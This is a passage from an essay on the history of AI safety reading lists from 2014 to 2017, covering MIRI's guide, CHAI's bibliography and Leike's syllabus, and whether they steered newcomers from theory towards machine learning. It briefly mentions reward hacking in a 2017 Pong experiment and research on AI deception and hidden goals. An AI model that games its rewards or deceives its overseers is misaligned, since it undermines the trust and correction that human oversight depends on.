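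The Forum is a partial exception because it replaced MIRI's own site. But a separate team ran the Forum, so this is also mostly a change of publisher.

### Which lists led to which

80,000 Hours and Krakovna both sent readers to CHAI's bibliography, and Krakovna also linked to Leike's syllabus. A newcomer who began with Krakovna's list could reach CHAI's either directly or through 80,000 Hours.

Fewer links led to Soares's guide. Krakovna linked to MIRI's publications page and Leike to its agendas, but neither linked to the guide. Soares sent readers to MIRI's papers, workshops and forum. A newcomer who started with MIRI would have found mostly theory, while theory was about a sixth of the technical reading on the list that 80,000 Hours led to.

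CHAI's compilers also appear to have copied from Leike. Their list contains 16 of his 19 textbooks, often with the same chapters, such as chapters 2–5 of Marcus Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and chapters 1–17 of the standard AI textbook. Both lists describe Michael Nielsen's book on neural networks as "more entry-level", and both misspell the name of the physicist David MacKay. 80,000 Hours could have copied CHAI's books into its reading list later, but this is unlikely because it was telling people not to use that list. The two lists' agreement about prerequisites therefore mostly reflects a single judgement.

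Hutter's book also changed category on the way. Leike listed it under reinforcement learning, and CHAI under foundational work, where it counts towards theory.

The research agendas were linked too. Mallah (2017), a map of research topics that FLI's Richard Mallah last edited on 2 January 2017, acknowledges borrowing heavily from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, FLI's earlier priorities and both of MIRI's agendas. Its topics include MIRI's "informed oversight" and CHAI's cooperative learning, and Abram Demski, Andrew Critch and Jan Leike commented on it. By then everyone compiling lists was drawing on the same three or four agendas, and several compilers had helped write one.

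### How quickly new work reached the lists

Compilers could add a paper within weeks if they knew its authors.

| Work | Appeared | List | On the list by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | June 2016 | Leike's syllabus | August 2016 | About 2 months |
| *Logical Induction* | September 2016 | CHAI's bibliography | December 2016 | About 3 months |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | 24 November 2016 | CHAI's bibliography | Mid-December 2016 | About 3 weeks |
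| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | June 2017 | Krakovna's list | October 2017 | About 4 months |

The first delay would be longer if 80,000 Hours added the paper to Leike's syllabus after August. The second and third would be longer if CHAI added entries after MIRI announced the list in December. But all of these compilers had an advantage, because CHAI researchers wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, Critch co-wrote *Logical Induction*, and Leike, who had contributed to the paper on human preferences, had worked on his syllabus with Krakovna.

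MIRI was slower to update its own guide. CHAI and Krakovna both recommended *Logical Induction*, MIRI's best-known result on logical uncertainty, but it is not among the guide's readings on that subject. That section still includes Soares's statement that no formal theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty exists. Anyone who relied on the guide in 2017 would have missed the main work MIRI had published since writing the guide.

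In 2014, however, the guide was ahead of the research. When MIRI announced it that November, the technical agenda was unfinished and *Corrigibility* was the only one of its supporting papers already out. Soares had already divided the subject into six areas. The introductory papers followed over the next few months, as he reported in *MIRI's technical agenda*, and FLI's document of January 2015 already cited them.

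Ordinary machine learning papers took much longer to reach a safety list. The paper that introduced adversarial examples dates from 2013. CHAI's favourite paper on safe exploration is from 2012, and the one on systems that detect when they can't answer a question is from 2008. These papers reached a safety list only when somebody published one that included their subject.

The dates on CHAI's list count against the possibility that Soares left out machine learning because there was not yet much to recommend. Of the list's technical entries, one of which has no date, 46 are from 2014 or earlier. Of those, 39 are about something other than agent foundations, including the early papers on inverse reinforcement learning and much work on explaining a trained system's decisions. If new publications had caused the difference between Soares's list and CHAI's, agent foundations should have had a larger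 share of the older works than of the newer ones, but it makes up only 7 of the 46 older works (15%), compared with 13 of the 68 from 2015 and 2016 (19%).

The comparison is flawed because it includes only the older papers that still seemed useful in 2016. Few of them were written with smarter-than-human machines in mind, and in 2014 it would have been hard to see a paper on robot helicopters or image recognition as safety research. *Concrete Problems* later made that connection. Still, most of the 39 works were available to Soares, and he left them out because of what he thought a MIRI researcher needed.

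### Did research output change in the same way?

A count of publications would show whether the reading lists followed the research, but someone has to decide which publications to include, and that decision affects the answer as much as it does for reading lists.

The best breakdown by subject comes from *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which covers 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from a preprint server, where researchers put papers online before peer review. A language model turned each title and abstract into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and another program used those numbers to group the texts into five clusters. Kirchner and colleagues named each cluster based on its authors and recurring words.

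| Cluster | Articles |
|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 |
| Value alignment | 670 |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models that turn an input into an output) | 593 |
| Agent alignment (systems that act, mostly trained by reinforcement learning) | 567 |
| AI governance | 383 |

Foundations make up 988 of the 2,818 items outside governance, or 35%. This is close to the 33% average for the reading lists, but the agreement is probably luck. The clusters include work up to 2022, and "foundations" is a looser category than agent foundations. A short forum post also counts as much as a long paper, and Kirchner and colleagues found that theorists mostly published on the Forum while applied researchers mostly used the preprint server. They also suspected that they had missed many recent preprints. They trained a program to look for more, and with its additions the number of preprints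 was growing as fast as the number of forum posts. All of this makes 35% more likely to be too high than too low.

A few people also wrote much of the foundations cluster. Its five most prolific authors were credited with a total of 444 articles, or 45% of the cluster if none of them wrote together. Theory could therefore account for a large share of the field's output but a much smaller share of its researchers.

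Kirchner and colleagues concluded that the field began with foundations research and that the other clusters developed later. The reading lists appeared in the same order, with MIRI's guide first and the others from 2016 onward. Kirchner and colleagues also found that the combined output of the Forum and the preprint server rose from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, although the Forum didn't exist until 2018. If the timing is right, the newer lists came out before most of the growth. CHAI's list had 115 technical entries when Kirchner and colleagues could find only a handful of new articles a year. Most of CHAI's entries came from machine learning, and a search for papers about alignment would miss many of them.

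*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review that coded 128 papers and then added 44 from their bibliographies, found that researchers started publishing in earnest on getting machines to share human values around 2015. Leike's and CHAI's lists appeared about a year later, so the lists and the literature on this subject developed at almost the same time.

The largest database from the period, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, is less help. It contains about 360 papers and reports that safety organisations produced from 2016 to 2020. It separates technical research from work on subjects such as forecasting and governance, but puts decision theory and robustness in the same technical class, so its published totals can't show a shift between the two. Riedel and Deibel also used CHAI's and Krakovna's lists to find papers, so the database isn't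 an independent check on those lists. They noted that by 2020 MIRI no longer published its research by default, which would make any later count of papers understate how much theory people were doing.

The number of machine learning papers in the database depends on Riedel and Deibel's rule for including them. They left out a paper if its authors would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. In the comments under *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a critic who appears to be Jacob Steinhardt noted that the database included one robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that had DeepMind co-authors, but left out another from the same year that had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. The critic suspected that papers on verification would have qualified easily if MIRI had written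 them, even if few academics noticed them. Riedel replied that borderline DeepMind papers should probably come out too, and that the two compilers lacked the expertise to judge which papers mattered most.

Applying a rule like that to CHAI's list would remove many of its entries on robustness and transparency, since most of them came out of work on ordinary machine learning problems. But dropping both categories completely, including *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's own machine learning agenda, only raises the theory share to 20 ÷ 63, or 32%, which is still less than half of Soares's.

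## Did newcomers follow the lists, and did it change what they worked on?

Nate Soares credited Louie Helm's course list with starting him towards his job at MIRI. A colleague who joined in 2015, apparently Scott Garrabrant, said he had read almost none of the books MIRI recommended. He was replying, probably in 2021, to a LessWrong reader who had asked whether the research guide still prepared people for everything MIRI was working on.

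He reduced MIRI's list to general advice. He said that people who want a philosophically solid understanding of anything should learn mathematics, and that people entering a field without settled methods should learn widely. If they want to understand minds, they might spend a little more time on subjects such as logic, probability and optimisation (in which he included machine learning). But he warned against studying all this for two years and then asking MIRI for a job, and advised anyone with that plan to talk to somebody at MIRI first.

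He also believed Soares had learned a lot of mathematics from many of the same books, so the two accounts are compatible. Another researcher recommended the reader textbooks for their own research programme, including two on "bandits", the mathematics of choosing between slot machines when you don't know their odds. A student who hoped to work with that researcher would have done better to ask them what to read than to follow a general list.

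Soares is the clearest case of someone who followed a list into agent foundations. The clearest case in machine learning is Daniel Ziegler, who used Josh Achiam's list to prepare for OpenAI. Ziegler had already chosen his kind of work, and even his team, before he began reading, so the list helped him get there but can't have changed his direction.

Decision theory also attracted people before MIRI had a guide to it. A commenter on *What just happened*, a 2026 LessWrong retrospective, recalled becoming a research associate when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, hoping to do the mathematics of decision theory. The commenter found less of it than they wanted and an overwhelming amount of email about saving the world, and left the programme later that year. Some of Soares's readers in 2014 presumably had the same interest and would have studied decision theory whatever he put in the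 guide.

### How Jan Leike changed direction

In the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike explained why he moved from theory to machine learning. He became interested in the safety of very capable AI around 2012, during a master's degree, after reading "a whole bunch of stuff online", but he named no reading list. He was working on software verification at the time. He then came across AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, and went to Hutter for a doctorate. Nobody knew how people would eventually build very capable AI, so Leike wanted to work on something general that would not go out of date. Soares was using much the same argument for theory at MIRI.

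Which worlds AIXI favours depends on the programming language used to describe them, and Leike's thesis showed that AIXI is not optimal in any sense that avoids this choice. He had better results with a variant that uses Thompson sampling. This agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to how much it believes each, and acts for a while as if that one were true. In the long run, it learns to act as well as possible.

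He also worked with MIRI on a problem that Demski and Garrabrant later used Emmy to illustrate. AIXI can't consider any world that contains an AIXI, so two such agents can't consider the truth about each other. Leike and his collaborators designed agents that can consider worlds containing agents like themselves. These agents eventually learn to predict one another and reach a Nash equilibrium, where none could do better by changing only its own strategy.

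Two results from DeepMind then changed Leike's mind: the *Nature* paper on DQN, the game-playing method that Ziegler later rebuilt, and AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He concluded that deep reinforcement learning was promising and that safety researchers should work on it. He was trained to prove theorems, but there was very little theory about these systems to build on, and what there was suggested that they shouldn't work.

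He mentioned that learning can break down even in a world with two states. In a standard example, every reward is zero, so both states are really worth nothing. The program stores a single number, *w*, and values the first state at *w* and the second at 2*w*. The first state leads to the second, so after each such move the program compares its value for the first state with

0 + γ × 2*w*.

If *w* is 1 and γ is 0.99, the program estimates the first state's value as 1, but the target is 1.98. Moving a tenth of the way towards the target raises *w* to 1.098, which raises the target to about 2.17. If the program keeps learning from this one move, *w* grows forever, though the right answer is 0. Mathematicians had no general guarantee that a neural network, which is far more complicated than one number, would do better, but engineers could often tune the systems until they worked. Leike saw that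 he could take an existing agent and make gradual progress by experiment, while many clever people had failed to find the missing theory.

Leike therefore changed direction because of experimental results. His syllabus came later, published by 80,000 Hours about five months after the AlphaGo match. His students may have turned to neural networks on his advice, but they had seen the match too. He gave the interview more than three years after these events, and people tend to make their careers sound more orderly in hindsight, but his publications and change of employer fit his account well.

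### What the surveys found

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people whose careers its staff thought especially promising. Most were doing or interested in work on the long-term future. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, thinks most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018, nearly the same period as the reading lists. Open Philanthropy reported that 39% had a doctorate or were working on one, and 68% had studied a science, engineering or mathematical subject.

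Respondents named the four or so things that had most increased the good they expected to do, such as a book or a supportive family. Open Philanthropy could attribute about 38% of the 867 answers to a specific person, organisation, piece of writing or discussion group. Within that 38%, organisations got roughly 40% of the credit, people the respondent had dealt with directly got 30%, written works got 15% and groups got 10%. Written works therefore account for about 6% of all answers, or around 50 mentions across every book, blog and article named.

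The writers who ranked highest as influences were Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer, none of whom is known for a study guide. Respondents could also name influences that Rose had not asked about, but none of these mattered to many of them. The popular blog *Wait But Why* came closest, and it was important to just a few.

This doesn't show that the lists had no effect. 80,000 Hours was among the most influential organisations, and Open Philanthropy's staff counted answers such as "Finding 80K online" towards its total. If someone found Leike's syllabus there and became a machine learning researcher, the credit might well have gone to 80,000 Hours. The question was also about doing good, so respondents might not have thought a change from logic to neural networks worth mentioning. And the survey reached people who had stayed, so someone who gave up halfway through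 a model theory textbook in 2015 was unlikely to be invited.

Memory is another problem. Respondents later chose the three most helpful influences from a list of 34. In a sample of 50 respondents, about 20% chose an influence they had left out of their original top four over one they had included. If people are this inconsistent about their greatest influences, they may not remember accurately which reading list they used five years before.

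*How People Get Involved in EA*, by Rethink Priorities, reports on a larger survey of the whole effective altruism movement, most of whose members do not work on AI safety. In that survey, 16.3% of respondents first heard of the movement from someone they knew and 12.8% from 80,000 Hours. About half said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. The charity therefore had a large enough audience to change what people studied, but these figures don't show whether it did.

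In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe careers advice and web forums as one of four ways the community sustains itself, alongside forecasting, research and prize competitions. Their article opens with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and goes to work at a company building language models, while reading safety papers from the forums in their spare time. This plausible route includes plenty of reading but no study guide. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the article as a warning that a close-knit group that relies on trust and reputation may come to think alike. If so, a newcomer might absorb the group's priorities from friends before opening any syllabus.

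Some insiders have the same worry. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Four of them said that people in the field don't think enough for themselves. Another comment came from Daniel Filan, one of the 17, who thought newcomers were too inclined to ask for the "community-approved way" of doing things, and a reading list can easily give them one.

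### Did MIRI send people the wrong way?

Between 2014 and 2016, the most detailed guide for new safety researchers did not teach neural networks, which turned out to be very important. One could accuse MIRI of wasting the time of talented people who might otherwise have spent those years learning how neural networks work.

Critics have usually focused on MIRI's research rather than its guide. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, nine of the 17 experts thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, and four said the same of its past research. Two of the experts singled out MIRI's use of idealised agents such as AIXI. The interviewer approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, so MIRI's side is missing. Ngo recalled in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that when people in the movement were "nerding out", it was usually more about decision theory or agent foundations than machine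 learning. That suggests newcomers would have picked up MIRI's interests from conversation as well as from reading Soares.

Evan Hubinger, who led the work on learned optimisation, defended MIRI to the interviewer. He said theory was the best anyone could do at the time, because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. By the time of the interview he thought the best work was all empirical, but empirical work had looked much less promising three or four years earlier.

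A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, a post about these interviews, wrote that some experiments could have been done years sooner. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR AI had trained a program to find weaknesses in Go programs that play better than any human. The commenter thought they could have done this soon after 2017, when the strong Go program Leela Zero became available, and that people could also have studied the insides of specialised networks earlier. The backflip experiment of 2017 supports the commenter, since reward hacking occurred there in a game as simple as Pong. Hubinger is right that there was less to experiment on, but a student could have started with what was available.

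MIRI's guide probably misdirected few people, if any. MIRI had three researchers when Soares wrote it, and 80,000 Hours estimated that the whole field still had fewer than 100 people in 2017. The period when the guide had little competition was also short, running from November 2014 to August 2016, when Leike's syllabus appeared. After that, anyone who looked around could find a list that started with machine learning. But the field was so small that losing even five good people would have mattered.

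The alternative was also uncertain. Leike and Achiam told their readers to study reinforcement learning. Filan pointed out that people had once expected the first generally intelligent system to look like AlphaGo, and might be repeating the mistake by now expecting it to look like a language model. A student who took Leike's advice in 2016 would have spent months on methods for playing games. This was still better preparation for work on language models than provability logic, because researchers later trained those models with human feedback and reinforcement learning.

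### What outsiders thought of the theory

The strongest defence of MIRI's guide is that hardly anyone else was working on its problems, but this helps only if the problems were worth solving. Open Philanthropy had tried to find out in 2016, before deciding on a grant, by asking four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts to anonymously review three of MIRI's recent papers. Soares (2016) answered the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

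One of the papers was about getting HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to trust reasoning about systems like itself. An outside reviewer pointed out that MIRI had not tried the method on a self-modifying program. The reviewer called the project high-risk and high-reward, and Soares agreed. An internal adviser doubted that the underlying problem would ever affect a real machine, which would presumably judge its own reliability from experience, as people do, rather than by proof. Soares accepted most of that too. He did not expect anyone to build an advanced AI out of logic, and used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying a reasoner with limited time to think.

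Another adviser expected machines to reason mostly by rules of thumb. Soares answered that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, the rule probably won't work well either. This is a good reason not to assume the difficulty will go away, but it doesn't show that the difficulty is serious. Rules of thumb sometimes work where exact methods fail, and, as Soares noted, humans manage to trust themselves most of the time.

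Soares and the advisers both expected that people would probably build the first machines smarter than themselves without a principled understanding of how those machines reason. Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make such machines safe, and how likely basic research was to change which kind of machine came first. He seemed to think safety would be harder to achieve than the advisers did, and he thought basic research had a better chance of making a difference. A reviewer can't settle these judgements about the future by reading a paper about proof checkers.

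The other two papers were about uncertainty in mathematics. An outside reviewer, who admitted to reading several MIRI papers without much care, thought the researchers were smart but lacked "computer science sensibilities". Another reviewer was "not extremely impressed". Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. One paper gave a way to keep probabilities consistent with each other, and the other gave a way to learn from patterns, such as those in the digits of pi. The simplest methods for these two tasks conflicted, and the attempt to reconcile them led to logical induction.

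*Logical Induction*, which CHAI's compilers soon rated highly, came out that same month, too late for the reviewers to consider. They may have been right about both papers and still have underestimated the line of research the papers belonged to. But nobody has found a practical use for logical induction that would answer the reviewers' main doubt.

### The argument ten years later

Commenters on *What just happened* were still arguing about this in 2026. One wrote that events had "resoundingly vindicated" the outlook of Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had expected advanced AI to grow out of existing machine learning. The retrospective's author replied that people could, as predicted, approach general intelligence without discovering anything fundamentally new about it, but that this did not mean experimenting on those systems was the best way to make them safe.

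Leike was closer to the truth than Soares on the broad question of whether existing methods would lead to general intelligence, so his list was better for a student who needed to understand future systems. Whether the student's later research would also do more good depends on how much anyone could have achieved with theory.

Another commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those of physics. The defenders replied that mechanics must have looked hopelessly messy before Newton too, and that few people had seriously tried to find such a theory of intelligence, compared with the effort that went into deep learning. The second claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether such a theory exists. The lack of effort may have left easy discoveries unmade, or people may have stayed away because they saw nothing to find.

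The commenters also argued about the steam engine, which one of them cited as something engineers built a century before scientists explained it. Another pointed out that James Watt's friend Joseph Black had studied how much heat it takes to turn water into steam, and that this had helped Watt design a better engine. Black learned this through experiments, so the example gives some support to each side, but little to the view that the theory should be finished before anyone works on a machine.

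Bárász and colleagues credit an early contributor to agent foundations with the main result in their paper on cooperation between programs. This contributor saw little connection between agent foundations and the safety of the AI that companies were building, and called it "only" a very enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. Others thought that was too modest, because theorists had worried early about deception and about networks with goals of their own, and experimenters now look for both in real systems.

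### AlphaGo, jobs and money

Even if newcomers did turn from theory to neural networks, the lists were only one possible reason. The AlphaGo match, MIRI's machine learning agenda, *Concrete Problems*, Leike's syllabus and CHAI all came between March and August 2016, so a student who changed direction that autumn could have been responding to any of them.

Jobs probably had a strong influence on what newcomers worked on, since a student could learn what to study from a job advertisement without a reading list. By late 2019, DeepMind's technical safety team had three groups, which studied the incentives of AI systems, how DeepMind's agents made decisions, and how to train agents from human feedback. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike said that engineers should have a master's degree in machine learning or practical experience with deep learning, and that the best qualification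 for a research scientist was probably a doctorate.

Machine learning also offered quicker rewards. Leike said that anyone could download ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and start testing a system on it within half an hour. Someone who did well on a recognised test like that could publish the result or get hired, but MIRI's students in 2014 had no equivalent. Leike wanted similar tests for safety, because people work on problems where others can see their progress.

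Machine learning researchers also seem to have become more sympathetic to AI safety. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The two surveys may have defined safety differently, so the true change could be smaller. If the change was real, doctoral students would have found it easier to get a supervisor's approval for a safety topic, whatever list they had read.

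The effect of funding is harder to assess. Commenters under *What just happened* complained that the field had depended on one large funder, Open Philanthropy, whose views conflicted with those of the field's founders. Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI helped create places for students who wanted to work on machine learning. But the commenters offered no figures showing that people changed their topics to win grants, and Open Philanthropy's advisers held their views before they had much money to give away.

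Leike suggested a simpler explanation, that the field was maturing. He described a natural transition from nearly philosophical arguments to abstract mathematics and then to experiments, and added that parts of the community were still in the earlier stages in 2019. This describes the change well enough but doesn't explain why it happened in 2016 rather than in 2012 or 2020.

These explanations overlap, since the people who hired newcomers often wrote the lists too. Achiam was on the OpenAI team that Ziegler joined, and Leike was recruiting for DeepMind by 2018. When a student read their lists and then learned deep reinforcement learning, both the list and the prospect of a job had played a part. The explanations do, however, predict different things:

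| Main cause of the shift | What we would then expect |
|---|---|
| Reading lists | Of two similar people who began in the same month, the one who happened to find MIRI's guide was more likely to choose theory |
| Results such as AlphaGo | Readers of every list, and people who had read none, turned to neural networks at about the same time |
| Jobs at new safety teams | People changed what they studied after the teams began to hire |
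| Grants | People who depended on grants changed topic more than people who did not |

Old application forms would be the easiest place to start. If MIRI, OpenAI or 80,000 Hours asked applicants what they had read, the answers would have been written at the time and wouldn't depend on what people remember now. A comparison like the one Biasi and Ma made between students who got an old syllabus and those who got a revised one would be better still. For example, MIRI gave its guide a new opening in March 2019, and whether someone first visited the guide the week before or the week after was largely luck. If MIRI had kept track of its visitors, researchers could compare what the two groups were doing a few years later.

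Researchers would need many visitors to compare two versions of a list. If one version led 30% of its serious readers into theory and another led 50%, they would need about 90 serious readers of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference that large, by the usual statistical standard. The total of 180 is nearly twice the number of people working in the entire field in 2017.
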